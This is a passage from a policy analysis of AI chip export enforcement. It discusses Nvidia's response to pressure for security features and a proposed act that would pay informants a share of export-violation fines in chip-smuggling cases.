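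Nvidia's record is encouraging for governments that want security features in software, since the company responded to pressure by requiring a free tool that already existed. The record doesn't show whether pressure would work for hardware. No firm has yet been pressured into delaying a chip, giving up performance or adding a tamper-proof package, all of which would cost far more.

### Paying people to report smuggling

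A government can also reward people who report chip diversion. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would have BIS pay informants a share of the fines it collects. The bill is modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in large cases and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2011.

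The rewards for informants could be very large. The civil penalty for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction, and the Chip Security Act would apply the same penalties to violations of its rules. For the $510 million in servers that allegedly went to China in the Super Micro case, the maximum would be about $1.02 billion. An informant entitled to 10 per cent of that penalty would get $102 million, far more than a smuggler could afford to pay each warehouse worker, driver and auditor to keep quiet.

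Informants can reveal things that a chip can't, such as a false lease or a plan to swap labels before an inspection. They also make audits more reliable, because anyone else present could report a dishonest auditor. Rewarding informants requires no change to the chip and gives foreign customers no new reason to distrust it.

The main difficulty is collecting the fine. A shell company in Malaysia may have no money left by the time BIS finds it, and an informant who expects no reward has little reason to take the risk. BIS could pay informants from a fund of fines collected from richer companies. It would also need enough investigators to follow up the tips, and the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of ten more staff for the Chip Security Act doesn't include that work.
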